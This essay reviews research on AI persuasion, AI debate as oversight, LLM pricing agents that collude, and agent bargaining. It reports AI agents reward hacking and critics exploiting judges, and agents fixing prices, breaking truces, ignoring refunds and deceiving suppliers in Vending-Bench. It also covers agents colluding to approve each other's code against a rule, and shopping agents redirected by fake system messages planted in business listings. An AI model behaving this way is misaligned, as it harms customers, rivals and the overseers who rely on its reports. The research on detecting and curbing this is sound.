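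In one test, real people compared pitches by the trained and untrained Llama for 49 products and preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%). This is very close to the result with simulated customers, which suggests that a simulated audience can predict which pitch people will like, at least when people have no money at stake and no way to check the claims. The test does not show that people liked the false claims in particular, since most of the trained model's pitches contained none. El and Zou did not run such a test for elections or social media.

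Simulated customers would be more realistic if AI agents did the shopping. A seller could then train its sales agent against the same kind of model that reads the pitch, as El and Zou point out.

### How persuasive AI already is

For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and humans try to change the minds of 6,923 people in almost 19,000 text conversations, most of them about British policy questions. The human persuaders included ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions.

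Talking to an AI raised people's agreement with its position by about 14 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a neutral chat. Elite debaters raised agreement by about 8 points and randomly chosen laypeople by about 5. Of the people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to humans. In another experiment, people could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

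The AI's advantage seems to come from writing more, and faster. It wrote nearly 300 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor judges of accuracy. Their sense that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of its claims that were false.

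In terms of the headphone shops, p is low and g may be high. But when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from about 13 points to 2, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Real campaigns can repeat their messages, but they also face opponents who answer back, and these conversations had none.

### AI debate

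In AI debate, proposed by Irving and colleagues, two AIs argue against each other before a judge who knows less than either of them. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than to refute. Suppose one AI claims that a company's accounts are sound when they aren't. Its story must hold up for every invoice, while its opponent only has to find one invoice with no matching payment. The judge can check that invoice without understanding the rest of the accounts. If this works, an AI's best strategy for winning is to tell the truth, whatever its other goals.

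*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews the early experiments with debate, which had mixed results. Short debates in 2022 did not help judges answer questions about a text. In 2023 and 2024, debate helped when the debaters could read a text that was hidden from the judge, and judges did better when the debaters were more persuasive. Zachary Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that when nothing was hidden from the judge, debate was not consistently better than letting the judge answer alone.

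In their own experiments, Carro and colleagues had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each human judge answered a two-choice question before and after reading one debate. The researchers recruited roughly equal numbers of people with right and wrong beliefs about the general topic. They also tested AI judges, and without any planted beliefs these scored as follows:

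| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

When other people questioned a single AI that argued for one answer, right or wrong, their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Having an opposing AI therefore helped human judges, although their 57.6% accuracy in debates was still not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Combining several people's verdicts, with more weight for the more confident, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion among the judges after the debate did not improve accuracy. A small model like Gemma was less accurate after hearing both sides than when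 it heard no arguments.

A second use of debate trains the debaters, which is closer to what El and Zou did. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model as a judge that had no answer key. When the model was rewarded only for convincing the judge, its rewards kept rising while its answers got worse. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it resembles what happened with the shops, where false claims could sell headphones.

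The researchers then added a critic, played by the same model, which earned more when the judge rejected the solution. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a model trained with the answer key. The difference at the peak is small, but without the critic, accuracy fell as training continued, and a developer without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

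### How a debater can win without being right

The critic in this experiment was also competing for the judge's approval. In early trials it wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem, whether the solution was right or wrong. Kenton and colleagues had to limit its critiques to 150 words, even though some real errors take longer to explain. They think that critics will by default learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrain them. They also cite concurrent work by Wells and colleagues, who found that debate training improved a model's answers but also taught its critic to win with spurious objections.

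Human judges have similar weaknesses. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to judge AI debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to exploit known biases in human judgement. The rewriting moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether its suspect was guilty or innocent. This happened even though the other side could answer. The researchers had kept only rewrites that swayed at least one AI judge, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary debates. Judges were also right more often when the truthful side spoke first (63%) than when it spoke second (41%).

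A more theoretical obstacle is the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a lie can be hard to refute even for an opponent as capable as the liar. Suppose an AI supports a false conclusion with 100 smaller claims, of which 99 are true, and neither debater can find the false one in a reasonable time. The honest debater can say there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest debater could say the same about a correct argument, and the judge can't tell the two situations apart.

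*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen et al., 2025) proposes a way around this problem. The second debater estimates how likely each claim is to be true, instead of having to find the false one. For example, it could give each of the 100 claims a 99% chance. If the chances are independent, the whole argument then has only a 37% chance of being sound (0.99^100). The first debater can dispute an estimate that is badly wrong, but if it can't find the false claim either, it has no good way to choose which estimate to dispute. The protocol depends on the first debater being unable to tell the claims apart in this way, and its guarantee is a mathematical result about idealised debaters.

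### What makes rivals keep each other honest

Debate also assumes that the debaters want to defeat each other. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) warns that advanced AIs might instead cooperate to deceive the judge. Commercial rivals can protect a falsehood that profits them all, such as a belief that headphones wear out after a year, without agreeing to do so. Competition exposes a lie most reliably when the lie helps one rival at the other's expense.

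A rival harmed by a false message must also be able to answer it. In El and Zou's experiment the messages competed, but neither writer could point out what was false in the other's message. In a real election, opposing candidates and journalists can do this. The answer need not be long. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had stronger models propose solutions to programming and logic problems and weaker models judge them. Nearly all the benefit of debate came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

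An answer helps only if the audience can use it. Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of models, comparing debate with letting the stronger model defend its solution unopposed. They scored each judge on how well it recognised both right and wrong solutions. Debate raised the score by 7 to 16 points in three pairs, mainly because the judges accepted fewer wrong solutions, and had no clear effect in the other two.

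In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was hardly better than the judge, and the judge tended to treat its objection as one more opinion. These differences may explain why only some pairs succeeded, but there were only five pairs, and both tasks have answers that a program can check. The explanation does fit a result from the detective stories, where people who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others.

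If the honest headphone shop called its rival a liar, buyers would have only one shop's word against the other's. It would do better to put both pairs on the counter, fully charged, and let buyers see which stops playing first. If this raised the share of buyers who catch the lie from 20% to 50%, the rival could not gain from lying even if everyone who still believed the lie bought there.

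## Competition on price, and how AI sellers come to collude

A buyer who can't judge a claim about batteries can still see which of two prices is lower. Buyers therefore need less expertise to benefit from competition on price than from competition over advice. Suppose two vending machines with different owners stand side by side, selling bottles of water that cost the owners $1.50 each. Every day, 100 passers-by would each pay up to $2.50 for a bottle. If both machines charge $2.50, each sells 50 bottles and makes a profit of $50. If one owner drops the price to $2.49, that owner sells all 100 bottles and makes $99. As with the two bakeries, the undercutting can continue until the price is close to cost.

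The passers-by get this low price without knowing what the water costs the sellers. When the goods differ slightly, some people stay with a favourite brand even if it costs more, so the competitive price settles somewhat above cost but below the price a monopolist would pick.

### Why repetition lets sellers keep prices high

Owners who compete every day can lose future profit by undercutting each other. Suppose both charge $2.50, and each plans to sell at cost forever if the other ever goes lower. An owner who cuts to $2.49 earns $49 more today but gives up $50 on every later day. Economists call it collusion when rivals restrain competition in this way, each expecting the others to punish anyone who undercuts. If the owners have never discussed it, the collusion is tacit.

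Whether the threat works depends on how much the owners value future profit. The discount factor δ is today's value of a dollar earned one period from now, so a δ of 0.9 makes it worth 90 cents. Impatience lowers δ, and so does a risk that the market will soon close. Let π be the profit that n equal sellers make together in each period at the high price. A seller who sticks to that price gets π/n every period, which is worth

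π/n + δπ/n + δ²π/n + … = (π/n)/(1 − δ)

A seller who undercuts by a cent gets nearly all of π once and nothing afterwards. Sticking to the high price is at least as good if

(π/n)/(1 − δ) ≥ π, which means δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

Two sellers need a discount factor of at least 0.5 to sustain collusion, and five need at least 0.8. The requirement rises because each of the five earns only a fifth of the profit by keeping to the collusive price, but could take all of it for one period by undercutting.

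This condition is easy to meet when sellers change prices often. At an interest rate of 10% a year, a seller who sets prices once a year has a δ of about 0.91, which is enough for a group of up to 11 sellers. If sellers set prices daily, δ is about 0.9997, which is enough for more than 3,800. Software that changes prices every hour would raise the limit further.

A cartel of 3,800 shops is still hard to imagine, because of practical difficulties that the condition leaves out. The other sellers have to notice a price cut. If that takes k periods, the cheat has the whole market for that long, and the condition becomes δ^k ≥ 1 − 1/n. With a δ of 0.9, two sellers can keep the price up if a cut goes unnoticed for six periods, but not for seven. The sellers must also settle on one high price out of many, perhaps without talking.

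The competitive price is also an equilibrium, so the theory shows only that collusion is possible. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) stress in *How language model agents reshape price competition* that the theory does not predict which outcome a particular pricing program will reach. Researchers have to find that out by experiment.

### From simple pricing programs to language models

Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that pricing programs can learn to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. The programs used Q-learning, in which a program tries out prices and keeps a running estimate of the profit each one leads to in each situation. They also learned to punish a rival that undercut them. However, such programs often need very long training, and a competitor may be able to exploit them.

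A language model can set prices without being trained to do so. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer were the first to test whether such models collude, in a paper circulated in 2024. Two copies of GPT-4 sold slightly different products that each cost $1 to make. The competitive price was about $1.47, and a monopolist selling both products would have charged about $1.93. In each of 300 periods, each agent received the prices and its own sales from the last 100 periods, along with the notes it had written for itself, and set a new price. The agents could not talk to each other.

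Every agent had instructions to maximise long-run profit, written in one of two versions. The first warned against anything that would undermine profitability, while the second encouraged exploration and mentioned that pricing below the competitor sells more. Neither mentioned collusion. Prices rose above the competitive level with both versions, but much more with the first, sometimes past the monopoly price.

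Fish and colleagues suspected the agents were avoiding price wars. To test this, they rewound completed runs, replaced an agent's notes with text expressing concern about a price war, and let the agent choose again. The agent chose a higher price than it had in the original run.

In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, a cheaper model, and got a weaker version of the same result. With the first instruction, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5% above the monopoly price. With the second instruction, the average price was below the competitive level. By choosing an innocent-looking sentence, a firm could therefore raise its prices considerably, perhaps without knowing it.

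### How many sellers, and how different

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether collusion survives when there are more sellers or when the sellers differ. The agents ran on DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, and had access to their own prices, sales and profits but not the formula for demand. The researchers made an agent patient or short-sighted by instructing it to maximise profit over a longer or shorter period.

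| Sellers | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 2% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learning program that is still learning | 8% |
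| Two patient agents, one running on a larger model | 21% |

Three agents took longer than two to settle on a price, but adding the third seller left buyers worse off, possibly because it lowers the competitive price and so gives a successful cartel more to gain. With four sellers collusion was slower and less stable, and with five it did not take hold during the experiment.

It seems likely that the five agents failed to collude because they had trouble finding a common price without talking. Impatience probably wasn't the cause, since agents that care about long-run profit should easily pass the 0.8 threshold. All five ran on the same model, so sharing a model is not enough to make sellers collude.

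Short-sighted agents weaken collusion because the condition on δ must hold for every seller. In its general form, with D the profit from one period of cheating, C the profit from colluding and N the competitive profit, it is

δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − N)

A patient seller gains little from promising to keep prices high if its rival's δ is below this limit, because the rival will cut its price anyway. Unequal data has a similar effect, because a seller that can't see its rival's prices can't reliably detect price cuts or threaten to punish them.

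Buyers did not benefit when one agent was more capable than the other. When the agents ran on models with 32 billion and 14 billion parameters, the agent with the larger model set a high price and the other followed. Keppo and colleagues also cite a 2024 study of a real market, German petrol stations, in which Stephanie Assad and colleagues found that pricing algorithms raised profit margins only where all local competitors used them.

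How a firm sets up its agent can matter as much as the number of rivals. Bichler and colleagues tested language models as sellers of identical goods, where the cheapest seller gets every customer. Agents that saw the full price history and set a new price every period could keep prices high. Other agents received only a summary of their past results and chose a range of prices, with a probability for each, once every 25 periods. When these agents competed with each other, the price moved towards cost.

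When the two kinds competed, one agent sometimes charged a high price while the other learned to stay just below it. The first agent occasionally cut its price to win some sales. Buyers in such a market see constant undercutting but still pay well above cost.

Most simpler learning programs lead to lower prices in this market. Bichler and colleagues paired seven types in every combination and ran each pairing for ten million periods. Of the 21 pairings without the type called UCB, 20 ended near the competitive price. When two UCB programs competed with each other, the price stayed near the maximum.

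### High prices that nobody enforces

Sellers may keep prices high because rivals would punish a price cut, or just because their pricing rules are poor. To distinguish between these explanations, Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, copied a running market and made one agent cut its price by 10% in the copy, for example from $1.81 to $1.63. They let both versions continue with the same random draws and watched how the agent's rival responded.

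A rival that also lowers its price to $1.63 has matched the whole cut, which counts as a response of 1. Even a seller that considers only today's profit will match part of the cut, with a response of 0.29 to 0.44. Tran and Yu therefore call a response punishment only if it is stronger than that and the cut is unprofitable.

Q-learning programs had a response of 1.3, and the agent that cut its price lost money. Among nine language models that set prices without special training, only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts, and most models that wrote about price wars never started one. GPT-5.2 matched cuts almost exactly, but only two of its eight sessions had reached cartel-like outcomes.

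Some high prices came from a poor grasp of the numbers. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, charged far more than a monopolist would. When the researchers multiplied every amount by ten, as if the currency had changed from dollars to dimes, its prices fell to about the monopoly level. A seller that had worked out a profitable price would have charged an equivalent price in either currency.

Tran and Yu also trained an even smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, against different rivals. When the rival always copied the model's last price, the model learned to keep prices high but not to punish price cuts. When the rival kept undercutting, the model learned to match the cuts. The researchers then paired each trained agent with a copy of itself, and both pairs earned about 96% of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have made. But in the pair trained against the copying rival, either agent could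 have undercut the other and kept the gain. In the other pair, a 10% cut lost money in four of nine training runs.

Keppo and colleagues judge collusion by prices alone, because high prices hurt buyers whatever causes them. But high prices are likely to last longer if the sellers punish anyone who undercuts them. A seller that tries a lower price then loses money and has a reason to return to the old one. Without punishment, the seller makes more money at the lower price, and the others may have to follow. Fish and colleagues found signs of punishment in the way their agents' prices moved together, but prices also move together when each seller is only maximising today's profit.

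### A price agreement between vending machines

Real price-fixing often involves talking, which the agents in these experiments could not do. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, lets agents communicate in a simulated business. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a vending machine for one simulated year and tries to finish with as much money as possible. In the Arena version, several models start with $500 each and run machines at the same location. They can send each other emails, goods and money.

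In a July 2026 round, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol competed against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. The models knew that AIs ran the other vending machines, but each used a human name, so none knew which model it was writing to. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) reports that all three paid $1.50 for a bottle of water. Sol proposed that nobody sell it below $2.15 and promised that they would all sell out at a profit within days. After the others agreed, Sol charged $2.14.

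Opus sold no water that night. In an email, it accused Sol of manipulation but said it would not report Sol to the organisers because undercutting was competition, not fraud. It then lowered its price to $2.14. Sol complained to the organisers and demanded that they fine or disqualify Opus. The organisers sent their standard reply that they might or might not act on the report, and they never intervened.

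Some invented sales figures show why the agreement was weak. Suppose the machines together sell 90 bottles a day. At $2.15, each machine sells 30 and makes $19.50. If Sol charges $2.14, it sells all 90 and makes $57.60, a gain of $38.10 for one day. If both rivals match the new price the next day, Sol makes $19.20 a day, or 30 cents less than under the agreement. Those losses would take 127 days to use up the gain. If the rivals sold at cost instead, Sol would lose the gain in two days, but they would also lose their own profits for those days. Opus matched Sol's price, which cost it less than selling at cost.

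The passers-by saved a cent. They still paid 64 cents more than the water cost the sellers, and only further undercutting would have lowered the price.

The fixed end date also works against collusion. On the last day of the year, nobody can punish a price cut, so every seller has a reason to make one. If everyone expects that, the threat of punishment on the last day can't deter a cut the day before, and the same reasoning applies back to the start. Real shops do not know when their rivalry will end, so their agreements could last longer than those in the Arena.

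Opus 5 proposed or joined several other agreements and broke 11 truces over all its runs, while Sol broke two and Kimi broke one, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. At one point it recognised that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, but it later proposed price floors and suggested that the sellers divide up the products. Pogled.info, a Bulgarian news site, reports that Opus 5 sold stock to its rivals at a discount on condition that they respect its minimum prices, and threatened a price war when they refused.

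TechFeed reports that Sol finished the July round with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi with about $3,200. Sol had paid its customers $655 in refunds over six runs. Opus 5 had paid $8.54, after working out in one run that ignoring refund requests carried no clear penalty. Customers can compare prices before they pay, but they can't tell from a low price how a seller will treat them afterwards.

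Models differ greatly in how readily they collude. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel that raised the price of water to $3, according to Futurism. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 still joined cartels, but less often. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* then found that Claude Fable 5 was the only one of three competing models to start price-fixing. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

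In September, three newer models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7, played four Arena games without colluding. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that all three still deceived their suppliers. GPT-6 Sol, for example, kept goods it had not paid for. Four games are too few to show that newer models have stopped colluding, but they show that capable models don't always collude when they can.

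### What competition law can reach

The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade, and European Union law has a similar ban that also covers looser forms of coordination between firms. Neither generally prohibits a seller from matching a rival's price after seeing it. Two vending machine owners break the law if they agree to charge $2.15, but probably not if each sees the other charging $2.15 and leaves its own price there, even though customers pay the same in both cases.

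An agreement between people to fix prices is illegal even if software sets the prices. In 2015 the US Department of Justice charged David Topkins, who sold posters on Amazon, with price-fixing. He and other sellers had agreed on prices and used pricing software to carry out the agreement.

The law can also apply to firms that share information through a common supplier. The Justice Department brought a case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, on the theory that sharing data helped landlords coordinate. Keppo and colleagues found that prices were lower when one seller had less data, and they see this as support for the theory. They did not test a rule that takes data away from every seller.

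If human managers had written the emails in the Arena, the emails would be plain evidence of an agreement. A court might well hold the companies responsible for what their agents agreed to on their behalf, even if no employee knew. It would be much harder to prove that anyone at the companies intended to fix prices, which a criminal case would normally require.

The experiments of Calvano, Fish and their colleagues contain no messages that a prosecutor could use as evidence. A firm that just tells its agent to maximise profit has not agreed to anything with its rivals. Keppo and colleagues report that a senior Justice Department official has warned of "fully automated cartels operating without any human involvement". Competition authorities could ask legislators for new powers over such cases, but they would then need a way to tell collusion from high prices with other causes.

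Tran and Yu's method could supply part of the evidence. An authority can restore a copy of a company's pricing agent to an earlier state and test how it would have reacted to a price cut, which it can't do with the company's managers. It would need access to the agent, its instructions and its past data. Bichler and colleagues add that inspecting only the model and its instructions would miss a lot, because the same model can compete or keep prices high depending on the information it receives and how often it sets a price.

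### Remedies that researchers have tested

The simplest remedy is to tell the agents not to collude. When Garra added a warning to the DeepSeek agents' instructions, prices fell but stayed above the competitive level. In a smaller test by Keppo and colleagues, GPT-5 mini also responded to an instruction to avoid collusion. This remedy depends on each firm including the warning, and the experiments with different instructions suggest that a few other words in the instructions could weaken its effect.

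Garra's second remedy made high prices less profitable. It follows a model by the economist Joseph Harrington, which distinguishes fixed fines from damages that grow with the overcharge. Suppose the competitive price of water is $1.55. A cartel that expects the same fine whether it charges $2.15 or $3 has no reason to choose the lower price once it has decided to collude. If it must instead pay three times the overcharge and has a one in three chance of getting caught, its expected payment equals the whole overcharge. If the chance is one in ten, it still keeps 70% of the overcharge on average.

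When Garra deducted expected damages from the agents' profits, prices came close to the competitive level. The instruction that had produced higher prices no longer made a significant difference. The simulation's demand formula gives the competitive price exactly, but a real court would have to estimate what water would have cost without collusion, and firms would dispute the estimate.

The third remedy, adding a seller that set its prices at random, had the strongest effect. The other agents' prices fell even below the competitive level for a market that included that seller. A government could in principle run such a seller, but it would have to buy stock, pay staff and accept losses. Prices that stay too low could also drive out honest firms and leave buyers with fewer sellers later. Garra's agents had colluded only moderately to begin with, so the ranking of the three remedies might change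 with agents that collude more.

Authorities will often discover collusion only after it has gone on for some time. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) studied what happens then, though in a different setting. Two agents checked each other's computer code, and the rule was that they could approve it only after reading a complete record of the other's work, which was always too long to send. Approving the code anyway usually earned a reward, and pairs of agents learned to do so. This is collusion in a looser sense than a cartel, because the agents broke a rule together with no threat of punishment between them.

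Cahyono saved 15 such pairs for each of three models and changed one thing at a time. After the agents learned that the rewards had stopped, they still approved each other's work in 56% of rounds with GPT-6-Luna, 97% with Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and 100% with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. When a fresh agent replaced one member of a pair, the newcomer followed the rule as long as there was no reward, but the old member mostly kept breaking it. If the reward continued, the pair often started colluding again, even when the newcomer ran on a different model.

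Erasing both agents' memories stopped the behaviour in every case if the reward had also ended. Erasing only part of the memory usually did not. Letting the agents send the complete record stopped the behaviour without any erasing, because they could then follow the rule and still approve good work.

Pricing agents may behave differently. Earlier research found that Q-learning programs stop colluding when they meet a new rival, and Cahyono's attempt to test language models on pricing failed because fresh agents did not start from competitive prices. If the results do carry over to pricing agents, a fine and a promise to stop colluding would not be enough. The authority would also have to examine what the agent remembers, and a firm that erased its agent's memory to end the collusion would also lose useful knowledge about customers and suppliers.

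An online marketplace can act without waiting for proof of collusion. In 2023, Justin Johnson and colleagues proposed that platforms display sellers with lower prices more prominently. A seller that undercuts its rivals then gains more customers immediately, which raises D in the condition above and makes a high price harder to sustain. Johnson and colleagues designed the rule with Q-learning programs in mind, so it still needs testing with language models.

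Hiding each seller's prices from its rivals might also help, since rivals can't punish a price cut they don't see. But shoppers need to see prices to choose the cheapest, and a seller can send its agent to the same web page shoppers use. Personal offers would be harder for rivals to watch, though the buyer would then have to collect and compare them, or have an agent that does it well.

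## Bargaining when one side has the better agent

When a shop posts one price for everybody, a poor haggler pays no more than a good one. Agents could bring haggling back into ordinary shopping, because an hour of haggling by an agent costs its owner almost nothing. The price a person pays would then depend partly on how good her agent is.

Suppose a dealer's cost for a used bicycle is $60, and the bicycle is worth $100 to a buyer. Any price in between leaves both better off, so they have a surplus of $40 to divide. Two equally skilled agents would settle at about $80. This midpoint is the Nash bargaining solution for such a case, named after the mathematician John Nash, and *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) uses it as a benchmark for language models that bargain. A buyer whose agent wins a share β of the surplus pays

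price = value − β × (value − cost)

If her agent wins only 30%, she pays $88. That is 10% more than $80, but her gain from the deal falls by 40%, from $20 to $12.

Now a second dealer offers an equally good bicycle that cost him $65. He would rather sell at any price above $65 than lose the sale, so the first dealer can't charge more than about $65, however weak the buyer's agent is. Skill now matters only for the $5 between $60 and $65. (The dealers must not have agreed to keep prices up, as the vending machine operators did.)

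The second dealer helps only if the buyer's agent finds him and can judge his bicycle. Suppose the buyer thinks there is a 30% chance that its frame is cracked and the bicycle is worthless. The bicycle is worth $70 to her on average, so buying it for $65 would give her an expected gain of $5. She gains more by buying from the first dealer at any price below $95, so he can still charge her $88.

### Whether agents find the better offer

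In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market to test how well agents shop around. In the larger version, 100 agents shopped for invented customers among 300 invented businesses. A customer might want a plate of crispy flautas from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. An order that met every requirement was worth twice its average price to the customer, and any other order was worth nothing. The researchers subtracted what the agent paid from this value and added up the results for all customers.

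When the search tool gave each agent the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total gain for customers. Ordinary keyword search produced worse results, and longer lists made them worse still. With 100 search results instead of three, customers' total gain in the restaurant market fell by 4% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and 65% for Claude Sonnet 4.

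Most agents contacted only a few businesses, however many they had found. The first offer to arrive won 60–100% of the time and the third almost never did, which gave the fastest business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. An agent like this would pay the first bicycle dealer $88 if he answered first, and the buyer would not benefit from the second dealer's lower cost. Dealers would also gain more from answering faster than from cutting their prices.

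Models differed more in how easily a dishonest business could fool them. Some businesses in the experiment claimed false awards, and others planted fake system messages in their descriptions, such as a warning that the FBI was investigating their competitors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these tactics. GPT-4o and two small open-weight models often paid the dishonest businesses, and the fake messages could redirect all of these models' payments.

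These are 2025 models, and a developer could probably reduce the preference for first offers by making agents wait for several offers. Since the customers were invented, the experiment can't show whether real customers would have noticed their losses.

### What a weaker agent costs

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had one buyer's agent haggle with one seller's agent over real electronics, vehicles and properties, with no search beforehand. Both agents received the retail price, but only the seller's agent received the estimated wholesale cost. The buyer's agent had a budget. DeepSeek-R1 was the strong model, and GPT-3.5 and two small Qwen models were the weak ones.

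When both sides used the strong model, the average price was about $1.42 million, though the properties raised this average. Buyers with a weak agent paid $16,000 to $32,000 more than that, or 1–2%. Sellers with a weak agent received $98,000 to $201,000 less, or 7–14%.

The buyers' losses look small because even two strong agents agreed on only 6.1% off the retail price. With GPT-3.5 as the buyer's agent, the discount was 3.0%, so the buyer missed about half the savings a better agent would have won. The sellers' percentages also understate the harm, because their costs stay the same when the price drops. If the bicycle dealer's cost is $60 and he gets $70 instead of $80, his price falls by an eighth but his profit falls by half.

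Some buyers' agents paid more than the posted price, which normally limits what a weak agent can lose. This happened mostly when their budget was above that price and they told the seller so, despite instructions to keep the budget secret unless revealing it was necessary. Agents with large budgets also haggled less, and their average discount was up to nine percentage points smaller. A user who tells her agent she can afford more may therefore pay more. Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its budget in about 12% of cases, compared with 1.7% for DeepSeek-R1.

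Zhu and colleagues could not ask whether people noticed, because nobody owned these agents. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) made it possible to ask by using real people and their belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to sell and buy. Each person's agent had $100 to spend and traded on the company's Slack without asking its owner for approval. The agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

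The company ran four versions of this market at once, with the same people and goods. Two versions used only Claude Opus 4.5, the stronger model, and people exchanged their actual goods according to the results of one of these. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead of Opus.

For the same item, an Opus agent got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer than a Haiku agent did. Each difference was more than a tenth of the average price, which was about $20. People with Opus also completed about two more deals. One buyer got the same broken folding bicycle for $38 when Haiku was selling it and for $65 when Opus was.

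People did not seem to notice the difference. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated the fairness of their deals at an average of 4.05 with Opus and 4.06 with Haiku. Anthropic also showed participants their results from all four markets without saying which models had produced them. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 preferred the Haiku one. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time.

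The participants were a small group of volunteers from an AI company, and a larger survey might find that people do notice a little. But the volunteers had four outcomes to compare, while an ordinary shopper sees only one. Someone who sells a bicycle for $38 can't know that another agent would have got $65. If users can't tell that their agent bargains badly, they won't leave it for a better one, and its developer has little reason to improve it.

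### When the better agent doesn't take more

A more capable model does not always bargain harder for its owner. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) studied deals between companies in a supply chain and found that GPT-5.2 was a more generous buyer than expected when there was a larger margin to share. It struck balanced deals that left more of the surplus to the seller, which would have disappointed anyone who had paid for the better model to get a lower price.

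A good agent can also help the people it deals with. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), people traded in groups, with an AI that could advise them, coach them or act for them. Trades that began with an AI-assisted offer created more joint gain than the others. In games where the AI could act for people, those who never used it gained more on average than those who did. They may have been better traders to begin with, but the result does not fit the simple view that AI users exploit everyone else.

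The bicycle example assumes a fixed surplus of $40. In a trade with several terms, such as price, delivery date and warranty, a better agent may find a deal that is worth more to both sides. The weaker party can then do better even with a smaller share, since 30% of $80 is $24, while half of $40 is only $20.

### The end of profits from inattention

Many firms make money from inattentive customers, who forget to cancel subscriptions, leave reward points unused or keep an expensive mortgage when cheaper ones are available. An agent can check all of these every day. The Business Times' *How your AI agent may level the playing field against companies* argues that agents like Meta's Muse will let such people recover some of this money. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) similarly argues that agents could do much to reduce the great power online platforms have over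 their users.

Not everyone would gain, however. Suppose a subscription costs a firm $10 a month to provide. Of its 100 customers, 60 forget to shop around and pay $12, while the other 40 switch whenever an introductory offer ends and pay $7. The firm takes in $1,000 and just covers its costs. If agents make everyone switch, nobody pays $12 any more, so the firm can't afford to charge $7 and has to charge everyone $10. The 60 who used to forget save $2 a month, and the 40 who already switched pay $3 more.

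Profitable firms will try to protect their profits. The Business Times expects some to raise prices for everyone, charge agents more than humans, or give agents slower delivery and fewer options. The only countermeasure it reports in practice so far is blocking agents, as Amazon has done.

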